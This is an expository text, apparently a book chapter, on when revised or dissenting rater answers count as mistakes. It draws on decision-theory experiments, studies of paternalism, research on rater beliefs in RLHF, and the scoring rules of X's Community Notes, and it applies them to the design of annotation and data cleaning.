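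Language models did not benefit in the same way. All five main models that Tao and colleagues tested got worse at estimating film ratings when they revised their own answers, and two GPT-5 models showed a similar pattern. A designer therefore can't assume that a model's revised label is better than its first.

The order in which participants see information can help separate the two explanations. *Collab* (2026) studied people who marked suspicious parts of deepfake videos while they could see one another's labels. The labels became more specific over time, which the researchers interpret as constructive consensus, although they acknowledge that people also conformed. They suggest that future studies have people label each video alone before seeing anyone else's labels.

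A designer could take this further by adding one piece of information at a time and recording every change people make to their answers. In the painkiller case, the 30 people who said no would first see only the question and their own answer. Those who had hit the wrong key would probably notice. Next, they would read a few reasons from each side, without learning how many people held each view. The participant who had judged the user's message, and perhaps the one with the wrong safe limit in mind, might then find their mistake. They would learn only at the end that 70 people had said yes. If the nurse changed her answer only after seeing the count, the designer would have no reason to call her original answer an error.

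## Experiments in which people revise inconsistent choices

In May 1952, during a lunch break at a conference in Paris, the French economist Maurice Allais gave Leonard Savage the two choices now known as the Allais paradox. The table shows these choices as draws from 100 tickets. Seeing them in this form led Savage to reverse one of his answers and call his original answer an error.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
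|---|---|---|---|
| First pair, safer option | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| First pair, riskier option | nothing | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| Second pair, safer option | $500,000 | $500,000 | nothing |
| Second pair, riskier option | nothing | $2,500,000 | nothing |

Under one form of the independence axiom, outcomes that both options share, here those of tickets 12 to 100, shouldn't affect the choice. The two pairs differ only in those outcomes, so Savage broke the axiom by taking the safer option in the first pair and the riskier one in the second. He then switched his second answer to the safer option. Allais thought the original answers were reasonable, since giving up a certain fortune is different from giving up a small chance of one.

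Other people may stand by their original answers. In 1974 the psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky put similar choices to 29 people, gave them an argument against their choices and let them choose again. Few of those who had broken the axiom changed their answers. But the group was small and the money was imaginary.

### Accepting a rule and then breaking it

Someone who changes an answer after hearing an expert's argument may be embarrassed and not convinced. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, therefore confronted people with rules that they had accepted themselves. Their main experiment had 110 participants, mostly students at Ohio State University, and three stages:

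1. Participants saw a series of rules, drawn with coloured circles that stood for unknown lotteries. For each rule, they said whether it should choose for them or whether they would rather choose for themselves. Six of the rules were axioms.
2. They made 33 choices between lotteries, many of them taken from earlier studies in which people had often broken the axioms.
3. They saw each conflict between a rule they had accepted and their own choices. They could change the choices, drop the rule, do both or leave everything as it was.

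At the end, the researchers picked one decision at random and paid the participant based on it. If that decision was to accept a rule, the rule determined the participant's lottery, so accepting a bad rule could cost them money.

For example, suppose a black lottery offers a 20% chance of $10, a gray one a 40% chance of $6 and a white one a 20% chance of $7. A participant picks black from all three, but gray when white is removed. White is worse than black, so its presence shouldn't affect the choice, and the participant has broken the axiom called independence of irrelevant alternatives. They can change either answer or decide that the axiom is a bad rule.

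People might accept axioms just to please the researchers or to save themselves a decision. To check for this, Nielsen and Rehbeck added six control axioms, each the opposite of a real one. Under the opposite of transitivity, for instance, someone who prefers A to B and B to C should get C rather than A. Participants accepted the real axioms about 85% of the time and the controls about 10% of the time. But they were no better at following the axioms they had accepted. They broke these in 30% of cases and the ones they had not accepted in 24%, which is not a significant difference.

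The table shows what participants did about the conflicts. The rows don't quite add up to 100% because some people changed their choices but were still inconsistent.

| Axiom | What it requires | Conflicts | Changed the choice | Dropped the axiom | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant alternatives | If you pick A from A, B and C, pick A from A and B | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Dominance | Pick the lottery with the better chance of reaching any given amount | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% |
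| Transitivity | If A over B and B over C, then A over C | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Independence | Mixing both lotteries with the same third one changes nothing | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Branch independence | Replacing a part that both lotteries share changes nothing | 22 | 55% | 0% | 41% |
| Consistency | Same question, same answer | 52 | 79% | 0% | 13% |
| All six | | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% |
| All controls | | 124 | 20% | 35% | 33% |

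Nielsen and Rehbeck interpret the 47% as mistaken choices. That interpretation calls for some caution, because in 20% of the control cases people changed their choices to fit a rule designed to be unappealing. Confusion or a wish to obey probably explains part of the 47% too, but not all of it. People who had accepted both an axiom and its opposite changed their choice in 40% of conflicts with the axiom, compared with 19% of conflicts with the opposite.

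The conflicts that people left unresolved are harder to interpret. Fatigue probably played a part. In a version of the experiment where turning down a rule cost $1, participants faced more conflicts and left 33% of their first ones unresolved but 65% of their last ones. Others may have thought the rule good in general but wrong for the case in front of them. Nielsen and Rehbeck count these conflicts neither as mistakes nor as preferences, which greatly affects the results. People changed their choice in about four fifths of the conflicts they resolved, but they kept their original choices in half of all conflicts, counting the 37% they left unresolved and the 13% they resolved without changing the choice.

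The consistency axiom comes closest to asking a rater the same question twice. People who had accepted the axiom and then given two different answers usually revised their answers to match. This shows that they wanted to give one answer, but either of the original two could have been the mistake.

### Results for each axiom

In the overall figures, dominance has the most weight because it accounts for 194 of the 468 conflicts, and several conflicts from one person are counted as if they came from different people. *Reconsidering mistakes* (Bayle, Dubois and Varaine, 2026) corrects for repeated answers from the same person and tests, separately for each axiom, whether people change their choices to fit the real axiom more often than to fit its opposite. Nielsen and Rehbeck's own percentages show that the answer varies by axiom.

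| Axiom | Changed the choice to fit the axiom | Changed the choice to fit its opposite | Conflicts with the opposite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant alternatives | 78% | 14% | 42 |
| Dominance | 29% | 44% | 16 |
| Transitivity | 66% | 0% | 22 |
| Independence | 34% | 24% | 29 |
| Branch independence | 55% | 25% | 8 |
| Consistency | 79% | 43% | 7 |

Bayle and colleagues found a statistically reliable difference only for irrelevant alternatives and transitivity. They conclude that people see violations of these two axioms as mistakes, and that there is no evidence of this for the other four. But for branch independence and consistency, the differences are large and the control samples are tiny, so a real effect may have gone undetected.

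The case against an effect is stronger for independence, the axiom that Savage and Allais argued about. In another online experiment with 500 people, Nielsen and Rehbeck found that 31% of conflicts with independence ended in a changed choice, as did 31% of conflicts with its opposite. Participants also took a test of whether they stop to check tempting wrong answers. Those who scored below average changed their choices to fit independence about twice as often as they dropped it (36% versus 17%). Those who scored above average did each about equally often (27% versus 30%). This is only a correlation, but we would not expect it if careful thought led people to Savage's conclusion.

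Bayle and colleagues then repeated the experiment online with 451 people, using only the axiom about irrelevant alternatives. Again, people who had accepted and broken the axiom corrected more of their violations than people who had accepted and broken its opposite, but the average rates were 21% and 7%, compared with 71% and 17% by the same measure in the original experiment. In the online version, 51% of participants accepted the opposite axiom, so many may not have understood the rules or read them closely. The effect is probably real for this axiom, but its size seems to depend heavily on who takes part and how much attention they pay.

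Bayle and colleagues give two explanations for why people correct some violations and not others. They suggest that dominance, independence and branch independence are harder to understand because, as Nielsen and Rehbeck presented them, they involve mixtures of lotteries. They also describe violations of independence as a rejection of the axiom. These explanations are hard to reconcile, since people can't really reject a rule whose implications they haven't grasped. A designer who shows raters their contradictory ratings would likewise struggle to tell whether those who change nothing reject the need for consistency or haven't understood the contradiction.

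### Mistakes and changes of mind

Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, asked people about their inconsistencies without mentioning a rule. They had 596 Cornell University students make the same imaginary retirement investment decisions in several formats. For example, one format showed a gamble in two stages, and another showed it in one, with the odds already multiplied out. When a student's answers differed between formats, the researchers displayed both and asked whether it made sense to choose differently. They also mixed in placebos, which were pairs of answers that already matched.

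The 237 students who returned for a second session two to four weeks later made 46.0% of their inconsistent pairs match, but changed only 1.9% of the placebos. Over the two sessions, their inconsistencies across formats fell from 22.4% to 8.4% of those possible.

The placebos show that people don't change answers merely because someone asks about them. But a student who wanted to look consistent would also leave matching answers alone, so the placebos don't rule out that motive. Nielsen and Rehbeck's control axioms test for it better, because they put people under similar pressure to follow a bad rule.

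Benjamin and colleagues also asked students why they had revised or kept their answers. When students had revised an answer, they said that they had made a mistake at first in 45.7% of cases, and that answering the questions had changed what they wanted in 38.4%. The researchers treat both replies as support for the axioms, but only the first is an admission of error. If a student's wants changed, the original answer may have been right for that student at the time. Students corrected and called a mistake roughly a fifth of the inconsistencies they were shown (46.0% × 45.7%). When they declined to revise, they most often said that the two situations really were different (56.8%) or that they liked some of the options equally (24.9%).

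If revision uncovers what people really want, their revised answers should also be more stable over time. The students' revised choices were only slightly more stable, with 72.2% matching between the two sessions, compared with 68.1% of their original choices. Stability improved less than consistency did.

Revision did not reduce violations of one axiom, under which a choice made at a later stage should not depend on whether the person also faces an earlier choice that leads up to it. Students violated it in 13.9% of possible cases at the start and 14.2% at the end. Some of them may sincerely reject the axiom.

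### Why someone might keep the worse lottery

Nielsen and Rehbeck designed their dominance questions so that the worse of two lotteries looked better when people compared them line by line. Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, compare such questions to optical illusions, and it is no surprise if people take back an answer once someone has explained the illusion. Herweg, Hippel and colleagues instead chose lotteries where a person might have a reason to give the "wrong" answer. In one example, the computer draws a number from 1 to 100.

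| Lottery | 1–18 | 19–38 | 39–80 | 81–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| L2 | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Both lotteries offer a 20% chance of €30. L1 has a 62% chance of paying at least €9, compared with 58% for L2. L1 is therefore better by the dominance axiom, and it pays €9.78 on average, compared with €9.42 for L2.

Now suppose that the participant picks L1 and the computer draws 90. The participant gets nothing and knows that L2 would have paid €30. With L2, the worst disappointment is missing out on €21, when a number from 19 to 38 comes up. To see how much this could matter, assume that the pain of regret grows with the square of the amount missed. The average regret is then

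L1: 0.18 × 9² + 0.20 × 30² = 194.6

L2: 0.20 × 21² + 0.42 × 9² = 122.2.

Someone who feels this way may well give up 36 cents on average to avoid the larger regret. The argument depends on regret growing faster than the amount missed. If regret grew in proportion to that amount, average regret would be 7.62 for L1 and 7.98 for L2, so L1 would have both the higher average payoff and the lower average regret.

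In formats that showed which numbers paid which amounts, 52% of participants chose the worse lottery in at least one of two such questions. Herweg and colleagues showed another 112 people only the odds of each amount, and none of them chose the worse lottery. This result fits regret and carelessness equally well, because a list of odds doesn't show what the other lottery would have paid and also makes it obvious that L1 is better.

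People's choices on review are more informative. Among those who had accepted the dominance axiom beforehand, then broken it, and whose final answers were clear, only 13% dropped the axiom and kept the worse lottery. The rest switched. So someone could choose L2 because of regret, but few people who had accepted the axiom stood by that choice.

### What counts as intentional

Herweg and colleagues tested four axioms on 237 people in Bonn. They left out the control axioms because they suspected that these made the real axioms look better by comparison. They called the axioms "choice assistants" to make them sound less like instructions. Everyone reviewed their answers, including people who had rejected an axiom and people who had followed it. They saw all their answers on one axiom together.

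They then classified each person's behaviour on each axiom. They counted a violation as a mistake if the person ended up accepting the axiom and following it, and as intentional if the person ended up neither accepting nor following it. Of the cases that met either definition, almost 70% were intentional.

That percentage leaves out many cases. The published figures imply that participants initially broke an axiom in 380 of the 948 combinations of person and axiom. Of these, 167 (44%) were intentional, 73 (19%) were mistakes and 140 (37%) were neither. In some of the unclear cases, people accepted an axiom but kept breaking it, and in others they followed an axiom they didn't accept.

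The definitions also count someone as having broken the axiom intentionally if they had turned it down and then clicked through the review without changing anything. To count as mistaken, a person had to change a choice. In about 71% of the intentional cases, the participant had not accepted the axiom at the start. Some of these participants had presumably considered the axiom and disagreed with it. Others may not have understood it, or may have agreed with it but wanted to make their own choices.

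Herweg and colleagues checked how much this matters by counting only people who had accepted the axiom at the start, as Nielsen and Rehbeck did. The intentional share fell by about 30 percentage points for each axiom. Their percentages work out to 49 intentional cases and 71 mistakes, or 41% intentional. The nearest equivalent in Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment is the 22% of resolved conflicts in which people dropped the axiom. The comparison is rough because the two studies count cases differently, but more than half of the gap between 70% and 22% seems to come from which people each study counted.

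The way the lotteries were displayed explains little of the rest. When participants saw only the odds, the intentional share was still between 71% and 87% for the three axioms that people broke. The effect of the control axioms is unknown because nobody has yet run the same experiment with and without them. Participants in Bonn accepted the axioms 61% of the time on average, compared with 85% in Ohio, but they also saw different drawings, read examples about ice cream and worked in German.

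Much of the disagreement between the two experiments disappears if we treat them as studies of different questions. Nielsen and Rehbeck tested whether people follow rules they accept, and found that they often don't and that many then correct themselves. Herweg and colleagues also studied people who never accepted the rules. A designer who calls those people's answers mistakes is judging them by a standard they don't share.

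### Who gets to reconsider

Herweg and colleagues contrast this approach with that of Humphrey and Kruse, who repeated Slovic and Tversky's test with 147 people and real payments. Participants who had violated the independence axiom read Savage's argument for it, and those who had followed it read Allais's argument against it. Everyone then chose again.

| First answers | People | Followed the axiom the second time | Broke it the second time |
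|---|---|---|---|
| Broke the axiom | 60 | 32 | 28 |
| Followed the axiom | 87 | 54 | 33 |

The number of violations rose only from 60 to 61. If Humphrey and Kruse had asked only the 60 people who first violated the axiom to reconsider, violations would have fallen to 28, and the researchers might have concluded that more than half had been mistakes. But 33 people who had first followed the axiom switched to violating it, so following it was not always a settled view either.

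The direction of the violations also changed. At first, people broke the axiom about as often in the direction Allais defended as in the reverse direction, for which nobody has a good argument. Afterwards, the split was 50 to 11 in favor of Allais's direction. The reverse pattern may have been mostly slips, while many people found Allais's pattern worth defending. However, Humphrey and Kruse supplied arguments only for the axiom and for Allais's pattern, so the arguments produced part of this shift.

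The same thing could happen in the painkiller case. Suppose a third of the people on each side find the other side's best reason convincing. If the designer asks only the 30 who said no to reconsider, the no answers fall to 20. If the designer asks all 100, 10 people leave the no side and about 23 join it, so the no answers rise to about 43. Asking only the minority to reconsider can only make the minority smaller, so the designer would have to give both sides the same chance to reconsider before treating the changes as corrections.

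### From lotteries to chatbot replies

A designer could adapt Nielsen and Rehbeck's method by asking raters which general rules they accept and then showing them which of their ratings conflict with those rules. For example, a rater might agree that a reply about medicines is better if it suggests asking a pharmacist, but later prefer a reply about throat lozenges that leaves this out. She may decide that she overlooked the missing advice and change her rating, or that the rule was too strict and drop it. She could also keep both because she thinks the rule is sensible for painkillers but unnecessary for lozenges. The form therefore needs an "exception" option with room for a reason, so that the designer can tell whether a rater kept both because she saw an exception or because she was tired.

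Some of the controls would carry over too. The designer could include pairs of ratings that don't conflict, and a few rules that no sensible rater would want, such as "the less accurate reply is better". If many raters change their ratings to fit these rules, the designer should put little trust in the other revisions.

These percentages don't carry over to raters. They come mostly from students choosing between small or imaginary sums for themselves, on questions picked because people tend to answer them inconsistently. Raters usually judge on behalf of strangers, and the replies they compare differ in many ways at once. Two ratings that look contradictory may respond to a real difference between the replies. Similarly, in more than half of the cases where the Cornell students refused to revise, they did so because they saw a difference between two formats.

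Like repeated questions, the method can't catch a participant who misreads the task in the same way every time.

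## What happens when other people do the correcting

In the lottery experiments, people decided for themselves whether to change an answer. In most annotation projects, a designer or data cleaner decides for them, usually without asking. Economists have studied a related situation, in which one person limits another's choices for that person's own good.

### Removing other people's options

In *What Motivates Paternalism?*, Ambuehl, Bernheim and Ockenfels (2020) had 303 people in Cologne, called "Choice Architects", decide which payments another person, the "Chooser", could choose from. Each menu had three options, and architects could remove up to two. The table shows one of the four main menus.

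| Today | In six months | Total | Architects who removed the option |
|---|---|---|---|
| €0 | €15 | €15 | 5% |
| €2 | €9 | €11 | 15% |
| €4 | €2 | €6 | 31% |

Across the main menus, architects removed the least patient option 33% of the time. About 45% of them set a minimum level of patience on at least one menu, while 38% never removed anything.

The design rules out several other reasons for removing an option. Architects could send the chooser a message or mark an option as inadvisable, so they didn't have to remove it to express an opinion. Choosers ranked all three options before learning which were available, so removing one couldn't spare them temptation. Architects had a one in four chance of being matched with a real chooser, and their pay didn't depend on what they decided for that person.

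Most architects who intervened believed they were helping. In 65% of the cases where they removed something, they said the smaller menu was better for the chooser, though in 26% they said it was worse. Ambuehl and colleagues also measured these beliefs with money at stake by asking whether architects would add to or deduct from the chooser's pay in exchange for a smaller menu. On that measure, architects who removed more options did not perceive significantly larger benefits for the chooser, possibly because the task was complicated.

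### Temptations and ideals

An architect who wants to help a stranger has to guess what is good for them, and may start from their own experience. Ambuehl and colleagues distinguish two ways of doing this. Architects may think that others share their weaknesses, so one who always takes the early money and regrets it would remove that option from other people's menus. Or they may think that others share their ideals, or ought to, so one who is happy to wait would make others wait.

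The two explanations predict opposite patterns. If architects project their mistakes, the impatient ones should be stricter with others, and if they project their ideals, the patient ones should be. This assumes that people who choose patiently tend to have more patient ideals and make fewer impatient mistakes. To test this, the researchers had architects make their own choices online three to six days before the experiment, for example between €8 on the day of the experiment and €10 some months later. The different format made it hard for architects to copy their own answers.

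Among architects who removed options, the more patient were stricter. The most patient let choosers take about €1.04 less today than the least patient did, which is a fifth of the largest possible difference and a little under two thirds of a standard deviation. Patience didn't predict whether someone intervened at all. When the researchers made every architect pick one option for the chooser, those who had never removed anything projected their own patience about as much as the rest did. They had similar views about what was good for others but had chosen not to impose them.

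The link is a correlation, so something else may contribute to it. For example, someone who adds up the payments and notices that the impatient option costs €9 may both choose patiently and want to protect others from a bad deal. But the same pattern appeared in opinions about real policies. People who smoked or often drank heavily were less likely to support tobacco or alcohol taxes in neighbouring Switzerland. If they had been projecting their own weaknesses onto others, they should have been more likely to support these taxes.

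Architects took some account of what choosers wanted. They were stricter with people who described themselves as impatient and unhappy about it than with people who were impatient and content. But they also overestimated how many people would choose as they did, which psychologists call the false consensus effect. Patient and impatient architects both expected their limits to affect about one in ten choosers, although the patient architects' limits affected more. Among architects who intervened, 30% of the most patient quarter underestimated how restrictive they were, compared with 9% of the least patient quarter. Telling architects how people actually chose did not reduce the effect.

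### When the intervener knows what the other person wants

If architects rely on their own ideals because they lack information, telling them what the chooser wants should help. *Knowledge and Freedom* (Grossmann, 2024) tested this with 600 students in Cologne and Maastricht. Choosers could take €15 for certain or a lottery with an 80% chance of €20 and a 20% chance of nothing. Architects knew the odds, but some choosers did not. Architects could impose either option or let the chooser decide.

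| Situation | Architects who imposed an option |
|---|---|
| Chooser doesn't know the odds | 22% |
| Chooser knows the odds | 8% |
| Chooser doesn't know the odds, but the architect knows what the chooser would pick if they did | 31% |
| Architect can tell the chooser the odds, impose an option, or both | 10% |

In the third situation, an architect could justify intervening by imposing the option the chooser would have picked with full information. Many, but not all, of the 188 architects who intervened did this. They were 25 percentage points more likely to impose the safe payment if the chooser preferred it, and 13 points more likely if they, the architects, preferred it themselves. Grossmann concludes that the two preferences matter to a similar degree. The evidence for this is weak, because the 13-point effect could be due to chance and the study was too small to show whether the two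 effects differ.

Grossmann also fitted a simple model, in which an architect rates option z as

W(z) = φU(z) + (1 − φ)V(z).

U is the architect's own preference, V is the chooser's, and φ is the weight the architect gives their own. An architect who only wanted to carry out the chooser's wishes would have a φ of 0. The estimated φ was 0.43, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.22 to 0.64. But the model doesn't allow for a general preference for playing safe, which could account for part of that weight.

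Architects did lean towards playing safe. When architect and chooser both preferred the safe payment, architects who intervened imposed it in 43 of 54 cases. When both preferred the lottery, architects who intervened imposed it in only 12 of 23 cases, and in the other 11 they imposed the safe payment, which neither of them wanted. Grossmann therefore qualifies the earlier finding. People who intervene may impose an option they wouldn't choose themselves because it seems more respectable or harder to blame them for. Grossmann calls such options "cosmic ideals" and suggests that architects may fear feeling guilty if the lottery pays nothing. Although 23 cases are very few, a regression on all 188 shows the same tendency.

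Großmann (2025) keeps this qualification in *Paternalism and Rule-Making*, a dissertation that includes a later version of the study, and describes projection as asymmetric. But another experiment in the dissertation found ordinary projection. About 30% of architects set a minimum price for the sale of other people's personal data, and those who wanted more for their own data set higher minimums.

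In the painkiller case, a data cleaner who likes the short answer might still side with the nurse, because nobody gets blamed for recommending a pharmacist. Checking whether cleaners favour their own opinions wouldn't detect that.

### Informing people instead of overruling them

About 80% of Grossmann's architects told the chooser the odds, whether or not they could also impose an option. *VoxEu Column on Paternalistic preferences* (Urban, 2025) describes a similar result from an experiment by Bartling and colleagues with 14,000 people in the US, who strongly supported giving people information but resisted taking choices away.

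Among architects who could both inform and intervene, 24% of those who withheld the odds imposed an option, compared with 6% of those who shared them. Architects were about 13 percentage points less likely to share the odds if they expected ignorance to push choosers towards the architect's own preferred option. That difference came from an exploratory analysis, but the concern applies to annotation too, because a designer who likes the current result has less reason to clear up a misunderstanding that supports it.

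### Which beliefs should raters have?

Some ratings depend on what the rater thinks the AI system can do. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) give the example of a self-driving car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer, safer one. A rater who trusts the car's driving may prefer the cliff road. If the trained car steers imperfectly, it may go over the edge.

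Their model of raters has the same form as the Bradley-Terry formula, but the scores depend on what the rater expects the car to do next. To test whether real raters behave this way, they showed one group of participants a video of a car driving well, another group a video of a car drifting across lanes and crashing, and a third group neither video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips, each with a faster drive and a more cautious one.

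People who saw the crash preferred caution more than people who saw the good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video. The study shows that a short video can shift ratings, but not that it made them more accurate. Either video could mislead people about a particular car, and the designer chooses which video they see.

Dandekar and colleagues define the ideal belief as the one that leads raters to give the answers that produce the best-performing agent. They prove that, in a simple setting, if a rater misjudges the value of one action by δ, the trained agent loses at most δ/(1 − γ), where γ is the weight on the next step's reward relative to the current one. If γ is 0.9, an error of one point can lead to a loss of up to ten points.

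They also trained agents on simulated ratings in a small grid with a goal and two cliffs. The agents sometimes moved at random, and the simulated raters had different beliefs about how often.

| Agent's rate of random moves | Average score if raters assume no random moves | Average score if raters assume the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.92 | 7.92 |
| 10% | 3.11 | 1.47 |
| 30% | −4.07 | −3.70 |
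| 50% | −8.45 | −7.36 |

Accurate beliefs usually worked best, but at 10% the agent did better when raters wrongly thought it never slipped. By this definition, the designer should leave those raters misinformed. The definition also requires knowing which agent performs best, which the researchers could measure in the grid because they had set the rewards themselves. In practice, designers collect ratings because they don't have such a reward function, so they would have to use their own view of a good result to decide which beliefs are ideal. Dandekar and colleagues accept that finding the ideal belief may take "oracle knowledge".

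Their practical advice avoids much of this problem. They suggest telling raters about the system's known limitations, or regularly showing them what the current version does. A participant who rejected the painkiller answer because they assumed the chatbot often gets doses wrong could look at its record and decide again. The record would have to be representative, since ten hand-picked successes would have the same effect as the video of good driving. The nurse might look at the same record and still reject the answer.

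### Estimating what informed people would say

A designer can also estimate how people would answer if they were informed, without informing them. In 1998 the political scientist Scott Althaus did this using US opinion surveys that included political knowledge questions. He modeled how people's opinions varied with their knowledge and with characteristics such as income and education, then predicted what each person would say with the same characteristics but a top score on the knowledge questions.

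A simplified version for the painkiller case shows how much depends on the questions. Suppose 30 of the 100 participants are health workers and 70 people said yes, as before. The designer gives everyone two quizzes, one on the safe dose and one on the drug's less obvious dangers, such as its presence in many cold remedies. In each group, 20 people pass each quiz.

| | Yes answers among the 20 who passed the dose quiz | Yes answers among the 20 who passed the dangers quiz |
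|---|---|---|
| 30 health workers | 10 | 8 |
| 70 others | 18 | 12 |
| Estimated yes answers if all 100 had passed | 78 | 54 |

The estimate assumes that everyone would answer like the people in their own group who passed. For the dose quiz, that gives 30 × 10/20 + 70 × 18/20 = 78. The same 100 answers can produce a larger majority or nearly a tie, depending on which facts the designer counts as knowledge. Grossmann makes the same point about paternalism in general, arguing that judgments about which information is useful are themselves subjective.

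The method also assumes that people who failed the knowledge test would agree with similar people who passed if they learned the same facts. But people who know a drug's dangers may have read about them because they were already more cautious. Giving the facts to a random half of the participants and asking everyone again would test that assumption and leave the final answer to the participants. An estimate can't show that any particular person would withdraw their answer, so it can't identify individual errors. It is still useful for judging whether missing knowledge might matter enough to justify asking again.

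When people are asked again, the designer still chooses which facts to present and how. People may therefore respond to the rhetoric instead of the content, as the lesson on compound interest showed. The designer can reduce this risk by including facts that favour each side.

### From the laboratory to data cleaning

Like people who clean data, the architects made decisions about strangers, mostly with good intentions and without hearing the strangers' reasons. The false consensus effect could easily affect data cleaning as well. Suppose 5% of answers are slips and a cleaner sees a single no. If the cleaner believes 95% of people really mean yes, they should conclude that the no has a 50% chance of being a slip. If they believe 75% mean yes, the chance is only about 14%. A cleaner who overestimates how many people share their opinion will therefore see too many errors among the answers they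 disagree with.

Data cleaners also differ from the architects in important ways. The architects were mostly students with nothing to gain, while a company that cleans its own data has an interest in the result. The architects limited what someone would receive, whereas cleaners remove what someone said, which mainly affects the people who later use the AI system. Cleaners often have written rules and many answers from each rater, which could limit the influence of their own opinions. They may also work in teams, and *Groups Are More Libertarian than Individuals* (Doerrenberg, Feldhaus and colleagues, 2025) found that groups interfere less than people acting alone.

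The filtering in the driving study shows how data cleaning can remove more than obvious errors. Dandekar and colleagues kept 146 of their 259 participants. To be kept, participants apparently had to strongly prefer good driving to both a crash and running a red light, and to say they were extremely confident. Preferring the crash is a good sign of inattention, but preferring good driving with only moderate confidence isn't, and the published figures don't show how many people were excluded for that.

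A designer could adapt the method of Ambuehl and colleagues to test for projection among cleaners. Each cleaner would first answer the questions themselves, then decide some days later which of the participants' answers to discard. Several cleaners with opposite opinions would review the same answers, to separate bias from real differences in quality. If cleaners who had answered yes discarded more no answers than cleaners who had answered no, the cleaners' own opinions probably influenced what they counted as an error.

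## How deployed systems treat errors and dissent

People who clean data by hand may discard too many of the answers they disagree with. X (formerly Twitter) instead applies published formulas to the ratings in its Community Notes programme. Volunteers write short notes that correct posts or add context, and other volunteers rate each note "Helpful" (1), "Somewhat Helpful" (0.5) or "Not Helpful" (0). X shows a note under the post only if its ratings meet certain conditions.

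In the pilot version of Community Notes, X picked the note with the most Helpful ratings. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues, 2026) reviews research showing that contributors tended to favour notes written by people on their own political side. X therefore switched to a "bridging" algorithm, which looks for notes that people with opposing views find helpful.

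### How Community Notes scores a note

The algorithm models the rating that a person u gives to a note n as

μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n.

- μ is the overall level, or how readily people rate notes as helpful in general.
- i_u is the rater's leniency.
- i_n is the note's helpfulness.
- f_u and f_n are the viewpoints of the rater and the note, expressed as positions on a line. Their product is positive if both are on the same side of zero and negative if they are on opposite sides.

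X doesn't need to ask raters about their politics, because the algorithm infers all these values from the ratings. People who rate the same notes similarly end up close together on the line. In *Two Fault Lines*, Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) fitted the model to 212.9 million ratings and found that the main disagreement was between left and right.

The algorithm fits values that predict the ratings well, with a penalty for large values. According to *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026), the penalty is 0.15 for leniency and helpfulness but only 0.03 for viewpoints. So if a viewpoint could explain why some people liked a note, the model tends to attribute their ratings to the viewpoint rather than to the note's helpfulness.

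To appear under a post, a note needs a helpfulness score of at least 0.40 and a viewpoint score between −0.5 and 0.5. Notes with a helpfulness score below about −0.05 (published accounts differ slightly on the cut-off) count as "Not Helpful". The rest stay at "Needs More Ratings".

Suppose 100 equally lenient people rate two notes. The model has placed 80 of them at −1 on the line and 20 at +1, and the overall level is 0.17. If we ignore the penalties, a note's helpfulness score is the midpoint between the two sides' average ratings, minus 0.17. The size of its viewpoint score is half the gap between those averages.

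| Note | Helpful ratings from the 80 | Helpful ratings from the 20 | Helpfulness score | Size of viewpoint score | Shown? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.50 | No |
| B | 56 | 14 | 0.53 | 0 | Yes |
| A, after 10 of the 20 change their rating | 80 | 10 | 0.58 | 0.25 | Yes |

Note B appears with 70% support, while note A fails with 80%. Dawid-Skene would have treated the 20% who didn't support note A as inaccurate raters and given them less weight. In this system, they can block a note that everyone else likes, so a minority has far more power than under a majority vote.

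But the model doesn't record why the 20 rejected note A. They may have disliked its tone, distrusted its source or misread it, and the note's scores would be the same in each case. An error that one side shares therefore looks like a difference of viewpoint. Scattered errors do less damage. If 10% of the raters on each side pressed the wrong button, support for note B would fall from 70% to 66% and its score from 0.53 to 0.49, which is still high enough for X to show it.

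One additional rule does use the reasons that raters select. According to documentation from March 2025, the algorithm holds a note to a higher threshold, and may block it altogether, when an unexpectedly large number of people mark it as "Incorrect" although the model predicted that they wouldn't (Community Notes, 2025). This is a sensible way to look for factual errors, because someone who finds fault with a note from their own side probably has a reason other than loyalty. But the rule can only hold notes back, so it doesn't help when one side rejects an accurate note.

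Most Community Notes never get a verdict and keep the status "Needs More Ratings". In *AI Writers on Community Notes*, Purnell (2026) examined about 424,000 notes from September 2025 to March 2026, when X had also begun to let AI programs write notes for people to rate. X showed 8.9% of the notes written by people and 18.0% of those written by AI. "Needs More Ratings" covers both notes that hardly anyone has rated and notes with plenty of support from only one side. Purnell explains that the second kind keep this status because raters with other views might still approve them. New ratings can also remove a note that X is already showing (Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs, 2026).

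### How raters lose their influence

The model gives each side a say, but it doesn't give every rater one. X first fits the model to all the ratings, then drops the raters whose answers poorly match the outcomes, and fits it again. Community Notes' *Contributor helpfulness scores*, a page of the official documentation, defines the score that decides who stays:

(s − 10h) ÷ t.

Here t is the number of a person's ratings that count towards the score, and s is how many of those matched the note's final status. The last term, h, is the number of Helpful ratings the person gave to notes that raters across viewpoints considered harassment or abuse. A rating counts towards t only if the person made it within 48 hours of the note's creation and before they could know the outcome, and only if the note ended up as Helpful or Not Helpful. Raters need a score of at least 0.66, and those who have written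 notes must meet separate standards for how well their notes did.

Suppose the nurse from the painkiller case rates 20 notes about medicines, and 13 of her ratings match the outcome. Her score is 0.65, so the second round leaves out all her ratings, including the 13 that matched. Her score would be the same whether the other seven were careless clicks or objections based on her training.

The harassment penalty is harsher. A rater who matches the outcome 20 times out of 20 but once approves an abusive note has a score of (20 − 10) ÷ 20, or 0.5, and drops out. They would need 30 matches out of 30 to get back above 0.66. In Community Notes' published code, the penalty can be even larger for notes with higher harassment scores. The penalty makes sense as a defence against people who organise abuse, but a careful rater can lose their influence after one mistake.

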